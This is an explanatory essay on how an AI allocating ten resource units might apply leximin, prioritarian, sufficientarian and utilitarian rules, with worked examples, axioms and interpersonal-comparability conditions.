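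Leximin gives no weight to equality for its own sake. Lowering Cal to 5.33 would make everyone equal, but leximin ranks that outcome below (5.33, 5.33, 8), so Parfit's levelling-down objection does not apply. Maximin rates the two outcomes as equally good.

### How small a gain can outweigh how large a loss?

Leximin satisfies Pigou–Dalton and also a much stronger axiom, *Hammond equity*, named after the economist Peter Hammond. If a worse-off person gains, a better-off person loses, and the first person is still the worse off of the two afterwards, Hammond equity implies that the result is at least as good as before. This holds whatever the sizes of the gain and the loss, whereas Pigou–Dalton applies only when they are equal. For example, Hammond equity ranks (1.1, 2) at least as high as (1, 28), although the better-off person loses 26 points and the worse-off person gains only 0.1.

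d'Aspremont shows that a rule that follows leximin whenever a choice affects only two people must follow it for any number. So one cannot accept such a strong priority between two people but reject it when a tiny gain to one person means large losses for a million others. Hammond equity alone is enough to create this problem. Start with four people at (1, 10, 10, 10). By Hammond equity, (1.01, 2, 10, 10) is at least as good, since the worst-off person gains a little and one other person loses. For the same reason, (1.02, 2, 2, 10) is at least as good as that, and (1.03, 2, 2, 2) is at least as good again. A consistent ranking must then put (1.03, 2, 2, 2) at least as high as (1, 10, 10, 10). The same steps work with a million people, and each gain along the way can be as small as one likes. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies Hammond equity, Pareto and anonymity together.

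Whether this is acceptable may depend on what the numbers measure. Moulin imagines a town along a single road, with residents at both ends, that must decide where to put a public facility. If welfare falls with distance, leximin chooses the midpoint, while the utilitarian rule chooses the home of the median resident. Moulin finds the midpoint more appealing for a post office or police station, which meets a basic need, and the median more appealing for a swimming pool, partly because people in remote places chose to live there. This makes leximin look better suited to an AI that allocates necessities than to one that allocates pleasures. But the distances are the same in both cases, so the AI could not tell from the numbers alone whether it was allocating a necessity or a pleasure.

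### Rawls's difference principle

Writers often associate maximin and leximin with the philosopher John Rawls, and d'Aspremont calls maximin "the difference principle", which is Rawls's term for a different rule. Rawls's principle requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", and it measures advantage in primary goods, which are things people need whatever their aims in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that the principle covers income, wealth and positions of authority. Societies use it to choose an economic system, subject to equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. The least advantaged are a class, such as unskilled workers, rather than the individual with the lowest welfare.

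Ana's case shows how much the choice of measure matters. d'Aspremont quotes Rawls as saying that people's "greater or less capacities for satisfaction" have no role in judging whether basic institutions are just, so Ana's low conversion rate would not count. If an AI applied maximin to the units themselves, it would give each person 3.33 units. The welfare distribution would then be (2.67, 7.33, 14.67), leaving Ana with half the welfare she has under leximin. Rawls accepted that it would be unfair to use the same index of primary goods for people with serious disabilities, but he left their care to other principles, which he did not fully specify.

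Rawls's arguments also don't transfer easily. His main later argument was about reciprocity among people who produce things together. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) explains that this argument starts from an equal division of income and wealth. Inequality may then grow only as long as the least advantaged also gain, so nobody gets ahead at their expense. Ana, Ben and Cal did not produce the ten units and do not start as equals, so this argument gives an AI little reason to divide the units by leximin. Rawls conceded that, even for whole societies, views that guarantee a decent minimum and then maximize average utility were much harder to argue against than utilitarianism. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls 1974) also warns against confusing maximin as a standard of fairness with the rule of the same name for decisions under uncertainty.

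### Why no score reproduces leximin

Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off, which makes it violate continuity. This priority is also a problem for any developer who wants to train a system to maximize a number. If welfare can take any value on a continuous scale, no function, even a discontinuous one, can give every distribution a score that matches leximin's ranking.

Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short proof for rankings that always compare the same item first, and a small change makes it work for leximin with two people. Suppose that a matching score S exists. For every real number t, leximin ranks (t, t + 2) above (t, t + 1), so there is a gap between S(t, t + 1) and the larger score S(t, t + 2). For any larger number u, leximin ranks (u, u + 1) above (t, t + 2), because its worst-off person is better off. The whole gap for u therefore lies above the whole gap for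 t, so no two gaps overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, so each real number t would have a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, because a numbered list can include every fraction but not every real number. So S cannot exist.

The difficulty comes from the continuous scale, not the number of people. *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* (2026) constructs a score for infinitely long sequences that are compared from the first position onwards and whose possible levels come from a list. Each possible level for the first position gets its own interval on the number line. Inside that interval, each possible level for the next position gets a smaller interval, at most an eighth as long, and the same step repeats for every later position.

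### One number on a computer

A computer stores welfare on a finite grid of levels, so in principle a single number is enough to rank a distribution by leximin. If the levels run from 0 to 9, the AI can sort the welfare numbers from lowest to highest and read them as the digits of one number. The starting distribution (1, 4, 8) becomes 148. The distribution (5, 5, 8) becomes 558, so it correctly ranks above (4, 9, 9), which becomes 499.

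The numbers soon become too long. With 1,000 welfare levels, each person takes up about 10 bits. A double-precision number, the standard format for decimals in most software, has 53 bits of precision. That is enough for five people, who take up just under 50 bits, but not for six, who take up almost 60. (A more compact code that covers only sorted lists could fit six people but not seven.) With six people and the worst-off at level 500, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 64 apart, so a change of 50 levels for the best-off person can disappear in rounding. In a larger group, rounding would remove nearly everyone above the few worst-off from the score, and beyond about a hundred people the score could exceed the largest number the format can hold.

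An AI that only has to compare outcomes can avoid the problem by keeping the sorted lists and comparing them entry by entry. It can search for the best outcome by maximizing the lowest level, holding that fixed, and then maximizing the next lowest, and so on.

The choice of grid also affects the ranking. Leximin prefers (5, 5) to (4.999, 20), but if the AI rounds welfare to one decimal place, the worst-off people tie at 5.0 and leximin prefers (4.999, 20). Rounding only moves the discontinuity elsewhere, since 4.949 and 4.951 now round to 4.9 and 5.0. A developer who chooses the grid in effect decides how small a difference in the worst-off person's welfare must be for the AI to ignore it.

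### Approximating leximin with a prioritarian rule

A developer who needs a single objective can use an Atkinson rule with a high γ. When γ is above 1, each person adds a penalty proportional to 1/w^(γ−1), and the rule minimizes the total. If one person has half another's welfare, their penalty is twice as large at γ = 2 and 1,024 times as large at γ = 11. As γ grows, the worst-off person's penalty becomes much larger than the others. If the worst-off are level in two outcomes, their penalties cancel and the ranking depends on the second-lowest person. Hammond (1975), in *A note on extreme inequality aversion*, established the link between leximin and extreme aversion to inequality. Moulin states that for any two distributions that leximin ranks strictly, the Atkinson rule gives the same ranking once γ is large enough.

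| Rule | Units to Ana, Ben, Cal | Welfare distribution | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | 7.06, 2.41, 0.53 | (4.53, 6.41, 9.06) | 20 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 10 | 8.42, 1.58, 0 | (5.21, 5.58, 8) | 18.79 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 50 | 8.62, 1.38, 0 | (5.31, 5.38, 8) | 18.69 |
| Leximin | 8.67, 1.33, 0 | (5.33, 5.33, 8) | 18.67 |

At γ = 10 the allocation is already close to leximin's, but matching leximin in close comparisons requires a much higher γ. Leximin prefers (5, 5) to (4.999, 20), while the Atkinson rule does so only when γ is above about 3,466. With a million people, preferring everyone at 5 to one person at 4.999 and the rest at 20 requires a γ above roughly 69,000. Many people would consider it an advantage that the Atkinson rule with a moderate γ differs from leximin in such cases.

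Very high values of γ also cause rounding errors. At γ = 20, Cal's penalty in (1, 4, 8) is so small next to Ana's that it is lost when a computer adds them in double precision. The computer then gives (1, 4, 8) and (1, 4, 28) the same score, which is the violation of Pareto that leximin was meant to fix.

### Weights by rank

The other common approximation, which Endriss describes, is an ordered weighted sum. The AI sorts the welfare numbers, multiplies the lowest by 1, the next by α, the next by α² and so on, and adds the results. The factor α is between 0 and 1, and the ranking approaches leximin as α approaches 0.

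In the running example, any α below 0.5 produces exactly (5.33, 5.33, 8), which no Atkinson rule does, while any α above 0.5 gives all ten units to Cal. The switch is abrupt because conversion rates are constant and each person's rate is double that of the next worse-off person. Close comparisons again require an extreme parameter value, since ranking (5, 5) above (4.999, 20) takes an α below 1/15,000. With weights that small, the third person in a larger group would hardly count.

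Weights that favor the worst-off person less strongly can give that person nothing. For three people, the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, implies weights of 5, 3 and 1. With these weights, the AI chooses (1, 12, 12), which gives Ana nothing because her extra weight does not make up for her low conversion rate.

The weights also need to follow rank. Rosenfeld and Xu's proposed welfare objective for machine learning attaches them to people's characteristics instead. If the AI gave Ana a fixed weight of more than four times everyone else's, it would give her all ten units and produce (6, 4, 8), with Ben now the worst-off. To imitate leximin, it would have to change the weights as soon as Ana caught up with Ben.

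When a system learns from data, training it only to raise the lowest score may not produce the highest minimum. *APPA* (2026) compares ways of training language models to match the opinions of different groups. Training on the lowest group's score alone treated the groups fairly evenly, but on questions about opinions in different countries, it consistently left the worst-served group with a lower score than an adaptive method did. A developer who wants to help the worst-off group would therefore do better to compare training methods by the minimum score each one reaches.

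## Bringing everyone up to enough: sufficientarian rules

Sufficientarian rules give priority only to people who have less than enough, whereas leximin would put the worst-off person first even if everyone were flourishing. Harry Frankfurt proposed this view in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) as an alternative to caring about equality. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, quote a later remark of his: "The evil lies simply in the unmistakable fact that bad lives are bad." They follow Paula Casal in dividing the view into a positive thesis, that it is important to bring people up to a threshold of enough, and a negative thesis, that distribution among people above the threshold does not matter.

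Some public services already work roughly like this. Canada guarantees everyone basic health care and leaves some additional treatment to people who buy extra insurance. In 1973 the US Supreme Court accepted unequal funding between school districts, while acknowledging that every student should get an adequate education.

### Counting people or measuring shortfalls

Frankfurt's version counts heads. If θ (theta) is the threshold, the headcount rule scores an outcome by the number of people whose welfare is at least θ, and a higher number is better. A second version adds up how far people fall short:

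max(0, θ − w₁(x)) + max(0, θ − w₂(x)) + … + max(0, θ − wₙ(x))

The outcome with the smaller total shortfall is better. Both versions violate Pareto, because under either one a gain to someone who already has enough does not make an outcome better.

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, repair this with a two-step rule. In its simplest form, the rule first adds up g(θ) − g(wᵢ) for everyone below the threshold, where g is an increasing function like the prioritarian one, and ranks the outcome with the smaller sum higher. If the sums are equal, it adds up g(wᵢ) − g(θ) for everyone above the threshold and ranks the outcome with the larger sum higher. When g(w) = w, the first step minimizes total shortfall and the second amounts to choosing the larger total welfare.

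Suppose the threshold is 5. Ana needs 8 of the ten units to reach it and Ben needs 1, which leaves one unit. The tie-break gives that unit to Cal, who gains most from it, so the distribution is (5, 5, 10). The headcount rule produces the same distribution if it also breaks ties by total welfare.

With only 8 units, the two rules give different allocations. The AI can no longer bring both Ana and Ben up to 5, so at most two of the three people can have enough. The headcount rule with the total-welfare tie-break gives Ben 1 unit and Cal 7, which leaves Ana at 1 and produces (1, 5, 22). The two-step rule gives Ben 1 unit and Ana 7, which produces (4.5, 5, 8). The tie-break is partly responsible for leaving Ana at 1, since two people have enough in both outcomes and the headcount alone ranks the outcomes equally. But even without a tie-break, the headcount can favour leaving someone far below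 the threshold. In an example from Alcantud and colleagues, welfare runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is ½. The headcount rule ranks one person at ⅝ and another at 0 above the same two people at ⅜ and ¼, although the total is the same and the second outcome is more equal.

Measuring shortfalls without a transformation has its own fault. An AI with a single unit to allocate would give it to Ben, whose shortfall would shrink by 1, rather than to Ana, whose shortfall would shrink by only 0.5. Bossert and colleagues therefore require g to be strictly concave below the threshold. If g is the logarithm, the AI gives the unit to Ana.

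The headcount rule looks better when nothing short of the threshold is of much use. Suppose two people each need 10 points to survive and there are only 10 points to share. The headcount rule saves one person. A shortfall rule with a strictly concave g prefers (5, 5), and both die. Some rules in the wider family that Bossert and colleagues study add a fixed penalty for each person below the threshold, however small the shortfall. With a large enough penalty, such a rule saves one person in this case, and it approaches a headcount as the penalty grows. Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, consider a similar repair for such cases, though Cato does not agree that saving one is the right answer. The penalty seems reasonable for an AI that rations a drug with a minimum effective dose. It would be harder to defend for money, since someone just below any poverty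 line lives much like someone just above it.

### The axioms behind the threshold

The axiom of *absolute priority* separates the two-step rule from a prioritarian one. If one outcome is better than another for the people below the threshold, it is better overall, whatever happens to everyone else. The welfare of people at or above the threshold affects the ranking only when the outcomes are equally good for those below.

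With g strictly concave below the threshold and linear above it, the rule satisfies Pareto, anonymity and separability. It also satisfies Pigou–Dalton whenever the recipient of the transfer starts below the threshold. Above the threshold it is indifferent to transfers, as the negative thesis requires. The rule violates continuity. With the threshold at 5, for example, it ranks (4, 20) above (4, 6), but (4, 6) above (3.999, 20). No single score can reproduce this ranking, for the same reason as with leximin, but an AI can apply the rule using two scores per outcome, one for each step, however many people there are.

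Alcantud and colleagues prove that the headcount rule is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. Two are the familiar conditions of separability and monotonicity, the second of which requires that an outcome never becomes worse when some people gain and nobody loses. A third, *prioritarian threshold*, requires that there is some level such that having everyone at it is better than having one person below it and everyone else equally well off, however high their level.

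The fourth condition, *absolute individual improvement*, is harder to accept. Suppose that a rule ranks (0.6, 0.3) above (0.1, 0.5), on a scale where 1 is the best possible life. If the first person rises to 1 in the first outcome and to 0.99 in the second, then under the condition the rule cannot rank (0.99, 0.5) above (1, 0.3), although the second person would gain 0.2 and the first would lose only 0.01. Alcantud and colleagues do not present the conditions as obviously right, and they point out that anyone who rejects one of them has to reject the headcount rule.

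Those conditions mention a threshold, but Chambers and Ye (2023) derive one in *Haves and Have-Nots*. Suppose everyone has the same things. Their axiom, *sufficientarian judgment*, says that if a change to Alice's share would make society worse, no change to Bob's share would make it better. Together with anonymity and separability, this axiom allows only headcount rules and total indifference.

The core of the proof is that there cannot be three grades of share. Suppose there were, and call them good, middling and bad. Start with everyone's share middling, then make Alice's bad, which is worse. By the axiom, raising Bob from middling to good is now no improvement. By separability, it is then no improvement when Alice's share is middling either. So good is no better than middling, and the rule can only distinguish people who have enough from people who do not. Chambers and Ye apply this to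 goods such as food and clean water, so an AI could use the result without measuring welfare. The rule again violates Pareto, because Bob's gain does not count under the axiom.

### One family for all four rules

A sufficientarian rule can have any number of thresholds. In *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy*, Nakada and Sakamoto (2024) use thresholds to divide the welfare scale into bands and give people in lower bands absolute priority over people in higher ones. Within a band, the rule adds up welfare transformed by g. With no thresholds, everyone is in the same band, and the rule is utilitarian or prioritarian, depending on g. With one threshold, it is the two-step rule. With a threshold at every fraction, no two levels of welfare share a band, and the rule is leximin.

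In the running example, a single threshold at 5 gives (5, 5, 10). If the AI adds a second threshold at 5.2, it must bring both Ana and Ben up to 5.2 before giving Cal any of the spare unit. That takes 0.6 of the unit, and the rest goes to Cal, so the result is (5.2, 5.2, 8.8). More thresholds would bring the result closer to leximin's (5.33, 5.33, 8).

All these rules satisfy Pareto, anonymity, separability and a weak form of Pigou–Dalton, which requires only that a transfer to a worse-off person not make things worse. They differ in how much continuity they keep. Nakada and Sakamoto conclude that this is the only difference between the seemingly opposite rules of utilitarianism and leximin. That is true of the axioms, but the choice is less technical than it sounds, because giving up continuity at a threshold means deciding that no benefit above it, to any number of people, could make up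 for a slight loss below it.

### Crisp's chocolates

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, argues for a threshold by criticizing the alternatives. Leximin would give a chocolate to the worst-off person, who is in pain, rather than relieve the almost equally severe pain of a thousand others. Prioritarian rules avoid that, but they can put tiny benefits to many well-off people ahead of large benefits to a few badly off people. Crisp imagines 10 people at welfare level 1 and 15,000 at level 98. The first point above level 1 has a weight of 100, the next 99, and so on down to 1. Raising the ten badly off people from 1 to 51 is worth 3,775 each, or 37,750 in all. Giving each of the others a chocolate, which takes them from 98 to 99, is worth 3 each, or 45,000 in all, so the rule ranks the chocolates higher.

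A prioritarian can reply that these weights fall too slowly. Under the Atkinson rule with γ = 2, relieving the pain is worth about six times as much as the chocolates. But with more than about 95,000 well-off people, the chocolates again outweigh relieving the pain, and the same happens under any rule that adds up transformed welfare if the number of people is large enough.

Crisp also uses a case set in Beverly Hills, where one can give fine wine either to 10 people at level 80 or to 10,000 at level 90, and each recipient gains 2 points. Crisp thinks the smaller group has no special claim, even if the groups were the same size, because compassion no longer applies once people have enough. His principle gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits below the threshold, with more weight the worse off the recipients are, and no priority above it. When Larry Temkin criticized the case, Crisp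 replied in *Egalitarianism and Compassion* (2003) that the numbers stand for well-being and that the example is not meant to describe our world. Without that clarification, it is easy to read the case as being about money. A prioritarian might add that with γ = 1 a point at level 80 counts only 1.125 times as much as a point at level 90, a difference probably too small for anyone to distinguish by intuition from no priority at all.

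The chocolates are the more serious difficulty for prioritarians, but Crisp's view faces it too. Suppose the threshold is 25, and an AI can either rescue one person from torture, raising her from 1 to 20, or cure the migraines of several thousand people, raising each from 20 to 21. Everyone is below the threshold, so an AI that adds up shortfalls would cure the migraines. Crisp answers that the principle could give extra weight to the size of each benefit. But a prioritarian could say the same about the chocolates if she were willing to do more than add up benefits.

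A threshold can also make a small gain below it outweigh much larger benefits above it. Crisp accepts that raising one person from 22 to 24 would be better than raising any number of people from 26 to 100. Cato (2024), in *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability*, discusses a starker case. With the threshold at 10, the headcount rule ranks (11, 11) above (9, 10,000), even though one person gains only 2 points and the other loses 9,989. Prioritarian rules with moderate weights rank the two the other way, because their weights change smoothly.

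### How much is enough?

Crisp's tentative answer is that "eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough". Defining the threshold by needs would put it too low, in Crisp's view, because we can feel compassion for people who are very poor but whose needs are met. An AI would need a number, and the number matters a great deal. With ten units and no transformation, the two-step rule gives these results:

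| Threshold | Welfare distribution |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 4, 28) |
| 2 | (2, 4, 24) |
| 5 | (5, 5, 10) |
| 8 | (4, 8, 8) |
| 12 | (1, 12, 12) |
| 28 | (1, 4, 28) |

Raising the threshold helps Ana only until it reaches about 5.33. Beyond that, more of the units go to Ben because each unit helps him more, and above 8 Cal has a shortfall too. At 28 nobody can exceed the threshold, so minimizing the shortfall is the same as maximizing the total, and Cal gets everything. A developer who sets a generous threshold out of concern for the poor could therefore end up with a utilitarian system. A concave g reduces this effect, and if g is the logarithm, a threshold of 28 gives the prioritarian answer for γ = 1.

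Even if people agreed on a threshold, they might doubt that so much should depend on which side of it someone falls. Cato and Chung argue that continuity protects a rule against measurement errors, and prove that headcount rules violate it even if the threshold concerns something other than welfare, such as autonomy. Suppose Ana's conversion rate is 0.45 instead of 0.5. She and Ben can still both reach 5, and Ana gets 8.89 units. If her rate is measured as just 0.01 lower, they can't both reach 5, and the headcount rule with the total-welfare tie-break gives her nothing. The two-step rule also violates continuity, but at 0.44 it gives her 9 units, which brings her to 4.96.

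Some sufficientarians reply that the things justice is concerned with can have a maximum. Once a person is fully autonomous, for instance, more resources cannot make them more so. Cato and Chung answer that this does not justify a jump, because a quantity can rise smoothly to its maximum and then stay there. Yitzhak Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a weaker doctrine consistent with this, in which priority shrinks steadily to zero as people approach the threshold. Suppose a point counts 1 + 2(5 − w) times for someone at level w below 5 and once for anyone above. The AI then stops helping Ana at 3.5 and Ben at 4.5, which leaves a distribution of (3.5, 4.5, 17). This rule is continuous and gives no priority above the threshold, but it no longer guarantees that anyone gets enough, even when there are units to spare.

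Cato suggests keeping priority but replacing the single threshold with a range. One outcome is better than another only if the headcount rule ranks it higher at every threshold in the range. With a range from 10 to 50, the rule favours (11, 11) over (9, 10,000) at thresholds up to 11 and the reverse at higher ones, so neither outcome is better. This avoids the extreme sacrifice and reflects how vague "enough" is. But an AI that has to act would still need another way to choose between outcomes the rule leaves unranked.

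Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, argue that the literature rarely explains how to choose a threshold, and propose choosing it by vote. They show that if preferences are single-peaked, which roughly means that each voter has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it, some voting procedures give voters no reason to misreport their views. Simple majority with an odd number of voters is one such procedure.

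That condition is plausible if people vote for what they honestly think is enough, but it can fail if they vote to increase their own share. In the table, Cal does best when the threshold is very low or very high and worst in between. Ana and Ben would then vote for 5 over 2, Ben and Cal for 12 over 5, and Ana and Cal for 2 over 12, so each threshold loses to one of the others. A developer could reduce the problem by holding the vote before people know how a threshold would affect them. Voting would then give the number some legitimacy, which partly answers the charge that it is arbitrary, but it would not make the difference between 4.99 and 5 any more important.

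### The four rules side by side

In the table below, the sufficientarian row uses the two-step rule with a threshold of 5 and no transformation. It differs from leximin only in the last unit, which leximin divides between Ana and Ben and the sufficientarian rule gives to Cal. The two rules can differ much more in larger problems, because the tie-break determines who gets everything left over once everyone has enough. The table assumes that the AI knows what each division will produce. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) extends the sufficientarian rule to cases where it does not.

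| Rule | Units to Ana, Ben, Cal | Welfare distribution | Total welfare | People at 5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0, 0, 10 | (1, 4, 28) | 33 | 1 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 4.67, 2.67, 2.67 | (3.33, 6.67, 13.33) | 23.33 | 2 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | 7.06, 2.41, 0.53 | (4.53, 6.41, 9.06) | 20 | 2 |
| Leximin | 8.67, 1.33, 0 | (5.33, 5.33, 8) | 18.67 | 3 |
| Sufficientarian, threshold 5 | 8, 1, 1 | (5, 5, 10) | 20 | 3 |

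## What comparisons between people each rule needs

So far the AI has been given each person's starting welfare as a number, such as 1 for Ana and 8 for Cal. But welfare, like length, has no natural unit. Someone else could measure the same three lives on a different scale and give the AI different numbers, and that alone should not change who gets the units the AI is allocating. *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) compares a rule that fails this test to a person who is willing to run a distance in miles but not the same distance in kilometres.

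Economists express this idea as invariance conditions. An invariance condition lists the changes of scale that lose no information and requires the ranking to stay the same under all of them. When the welfare numbers carry less information, more changes are harmless and fewer rules meet the condition. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) describes each case by the statements about welfare that remain meaningful. In the table, w is a person's welfare number, *a* can be any number, and *b* must be positive. A subscript i means that the value can differ from person to person.

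| Information | Permitted change | What stays meaningful | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | fᵢ(w), with each fᵢ increasing | Whether a person is better off in one outcome than in another | None of the four families |
| Cardinal, no comparison | aᵢ + bᵢw | Also the relative sizes of one person's own gains | None of the four families |
| Ordinal levels | f(w), with one increasing f for all | Level comparisons | Leximin |
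| Cardinal units | aᵢ + bw | Difference comparisons | Utilitarian |
| Full cardinal | a + bw | Level and difference comparisons | Utilitarian, leximin |
| Ratio scale | bw | Also ratios of welfare, measured from a fixed zero | Utilitarian, leximin, Atkinson |
| Fixed unit | a + w | Level comparisons and the exact size of gaps | Utilitarian, leximin, Kolm–Pollak |

Sufficientarian rules are missing from the last column because their survival depends on whether the threshold moves with the scale.

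Comparisons between people add a great deal of information. With three people, three options and no two welfare levels equal, an AI can distinguish 216 situations if it knows only how each person ranks the options, and 362,880 if it can also compare levels between people.

The second row adds nothing to the first when the AI compares outcomes two at a time. Each person then has only two numbers, and changing the zero and unit of that person's scale can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order. This is why measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid Arrow's impossibility, as Sen found. Of the rankings defined in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004), only those that follow the welfare of one named person can be used without comparing welfare between people.

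The outcomes (1, 9) and (4, 4) illustrate the middle rows. The utilitarian rule prefers (1, 9), which has a total of 10 rather than 8, and leximin prefers (4, 4). If only levels are comparable, the AI may replace every number with its square root, giving (1, 3) and (2, 2), without changing the information. Leximin still prefers the equal outcome, but the utilitarian rule now ranks the two outcomes equally because both totals are 4.

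If only differences are comparable, the AI may subtract 8 from the second person's number in both outcomes, which gives (1, 1) and (4, −4). The first outcome still has the larger total, by the same 2 points. Leximin now ranks it higher too, because the second person appears to be the worst off in the other outcome.

### Comparable gains and the utilitarian rule

d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that the choice between these two kinds of information can determine the rule. They consider a procedure that receives everyone's welfare numbers for at least three outcomes and returns a complete ranking without cycles, whatever the numbers are. Only the utilitarian rule satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and two further conditions:

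- *Independence*: the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's welfare in those two.
- *Invariance for cardinal units*: the ranking stays the same when each person's zero moves separately and everyone's unit changes together.

Independence and strong Pareto together imply that only the lists of numbers matter. The lists (1, 9) and (4, 6) have the same total. Since each person's zero is arbitrary, the AI can subtract 1 from the first person's numbers and 6 from the second's, which leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0). Anonymity makes these equally good, so (1, 9) is as good as (4, 6). By strong Pareto, (4, 6) is better than (4, 4), so (1, 9) must also be better than (4, 4).

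With more people, the AI sorts both lists, subtracts the smaller number in each position from both, and repeats. For example, (1, 4, 10) and (5, 5, 5) become (0, 0, 5) and (4, 1, 0). Sorting gives (0, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 4), and subtracting again leaves (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which are equally good by anonymity.

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, finds a weakness in this argument. If levels are not comparable, it makes no sense to say that Ana and Ben have swapped levels, so anonymity has nothing to apply to. Anonymity would have to be about gains instead, so that it does not matter who gains how much. But Nebel shows that this stronger condition and strong Pareto imply the utilitarian rule without any invariance condition. A critic of utilitarianism would reject this stronger condition at once, because it gives a gain the same importance whether the recipient is badly off or flourishing.

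### Comparable levels and leximin

The leximin theorem keeps independence, strong Pareto and anonymity. It replaces the invariance condition with invariance for ordinal levels, and adds separability and *minimal equity*. Minimal equity excludes only leximax, which makes the best-off person as well off as possible, then the second best-off. Leximin is the only rule that meets all six conditions.

When only levels are comparable, the sizes of gains and losses have no meaning, so the AI cannot weigh a gain against a loss. For example, the first person is worse off than the second in both (4, 6) and (1, 9). Applying the same change of scale to both people can turn 1, 4, 6 and 9 into any four numbers in the same order, such as 1, 1.1, 2 and 28. A rule that prefers (4, 6) to (1, 9) must therefore also prefer (1.1, 2) to (1, 28).

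The rule cannot rate (4, 6) and (1, 9) as equally good either. A change of scale could turn 4 into 5 and leave 1, 6 and 9 unchanged, so (5, 6) would also be as good as (1, 9). Then (5, 6) would be only as good as (4, 6), which would violate Pareto.

Separability means the verdict holds whatever levels other people are at, and anonymity means it holds for any pair of people. The rule therefore favors either the worse-off person in every such conflict or the better-off person in every one. If it always favors the worse-off person, it satisfies Hammond equity and must be leximin. Otherwise it is leximax, which minimal equity excludes.

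Each condition is necessary, because dropping it lets in another rule:

| Condition dropped | Rule that the utilitarian theorem would then allow | Rule that the leximin theorem would then allow |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Leximin applied to each person's gain over their own worst option | Adding up ranks among all the levels that affected people reach in any option |
| Strong Pareto | Rating all outcomes as equally good | Rating all outcomes as equally good |
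| Anonymity | A sum in which Ana's welfare counts three times | Ana's welfare first, then Ben's, then Cal's |
| Separability | (not a condition) | The middle person first, then the lowest, then the highest |
| Minimal equity | (not a condition) | Leximax |
| Invariance | Leximin | Utilitarian |

The utilitarian rule also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so the two theorems differ only in their invariance conditions. Leximin requires only level comparisons, but d'Aspremont and Gevers thought these were not really easier to make than comparisons of gains once people's welfare can be compared at all. They regarded full cardinal comparability as the natural assumption, and it allows both rules. The two theorems therefore don't help an AI that can compare both levels and gains choose between the rules.

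### Priority needs a zero or a unit

Full cardinal comparability still excludes the prioritarian rules of the Atkinson and Kolm–Pollak families. With γ = 0.5, the Atkinson rule ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's welfare. It ranks (1, 9) and (4, 4) equally, since 1 + 3 equals 2 + 2. Adding 7 to every number gives (8, 16) and (11, 11), whose square roots sum to 6.83 and 6.63, so the rule ranks (8, 16) higher.

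All comparisons of levels and differences are the same as before, so the utilitarian rule still ranks the unequal outcome higher and leximin still ranks the equal one higher. The square-root rule's ranking changes because it depends on ratios, and 9 is nine times 1 while 16 is only twice 8. Atkinson rules therefore require a scale with a meaningful zero point.

Adding 7 to everyone's welfare doesn't change how a Kolm–Pollak rule ranks outcomes, but changing the unit can reverse the ranking. With κ ≈ 0.231, the rule ranks (4, 4) above (1, 9). If the AI measures the same welfare in units twice as large, the outcomes become (2, 2) and (0.5, 4.5). With the same κ, the rule ranks (0.5, 4.5) higher, because the gap between the two people in the unequal outcome has shrunk from 8 to 4.

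A natural place for the zero is a neutral life, one neither worth living nor worth not living. But some people may be worse off than that, and Nebel points out that Atkinson rules cannot handle negative welfare.

The AI could instead set the zero at the lowest level in any available option. Suppose that two equally miserable people can each gain 1 point, or one of them can gain 3. The options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the square-root rule ranks (1, 1) higher. If a third option would make both people 100 points worse off, the zero moves down, the original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the rule ranks (100, 103) higher. Anyone could therefore change the AI's decision by adding a terrible option that it would never choose.

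The difficulty extends beyond the Atkinson formula. Nebel proves that no continuous prioritarian rule can cover both positive and negative welfare and still give the same rankings when the unit changes. Suppose there were such a rule. By continuity, some loss *v* exactly offsets a gain of 1, so (1, −*v*, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Since changing the unit doesn't affect the ranking, we can double every number, so (2, −2*v*, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). By Pigou–Dalton, moving 1 point from the first person to the third and *v* points from the fourth to the second is an improvement. The result is (1, −*v*, 1, −*v*), so it must be better than (0, 0, 0, 0). But it consists of two pairs at (1, −*v*), each as good as (0, 0), so by separability and anonymity it is only as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).

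When all welfare is positive, the logarithmic rule needs a fixed zero for each person but no common unit. Suppose the AI measures Ana's welfare in units a tenth as large as everyone else's. All of her numbers are then ten times as high, and so is every product. The product for (3.33, 6.67, 13.33) rises from about 296 to about 2,963, and the product for (1, 4, 28) rises from 112 to 1,120, so the ranking stays the same.

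Without a common unit, though, nobody could say that the rule favours the worse off. If Ana's numbers were multiplied by ten, she would start at 10 and Cal at 8, so Cal would be the worse off.

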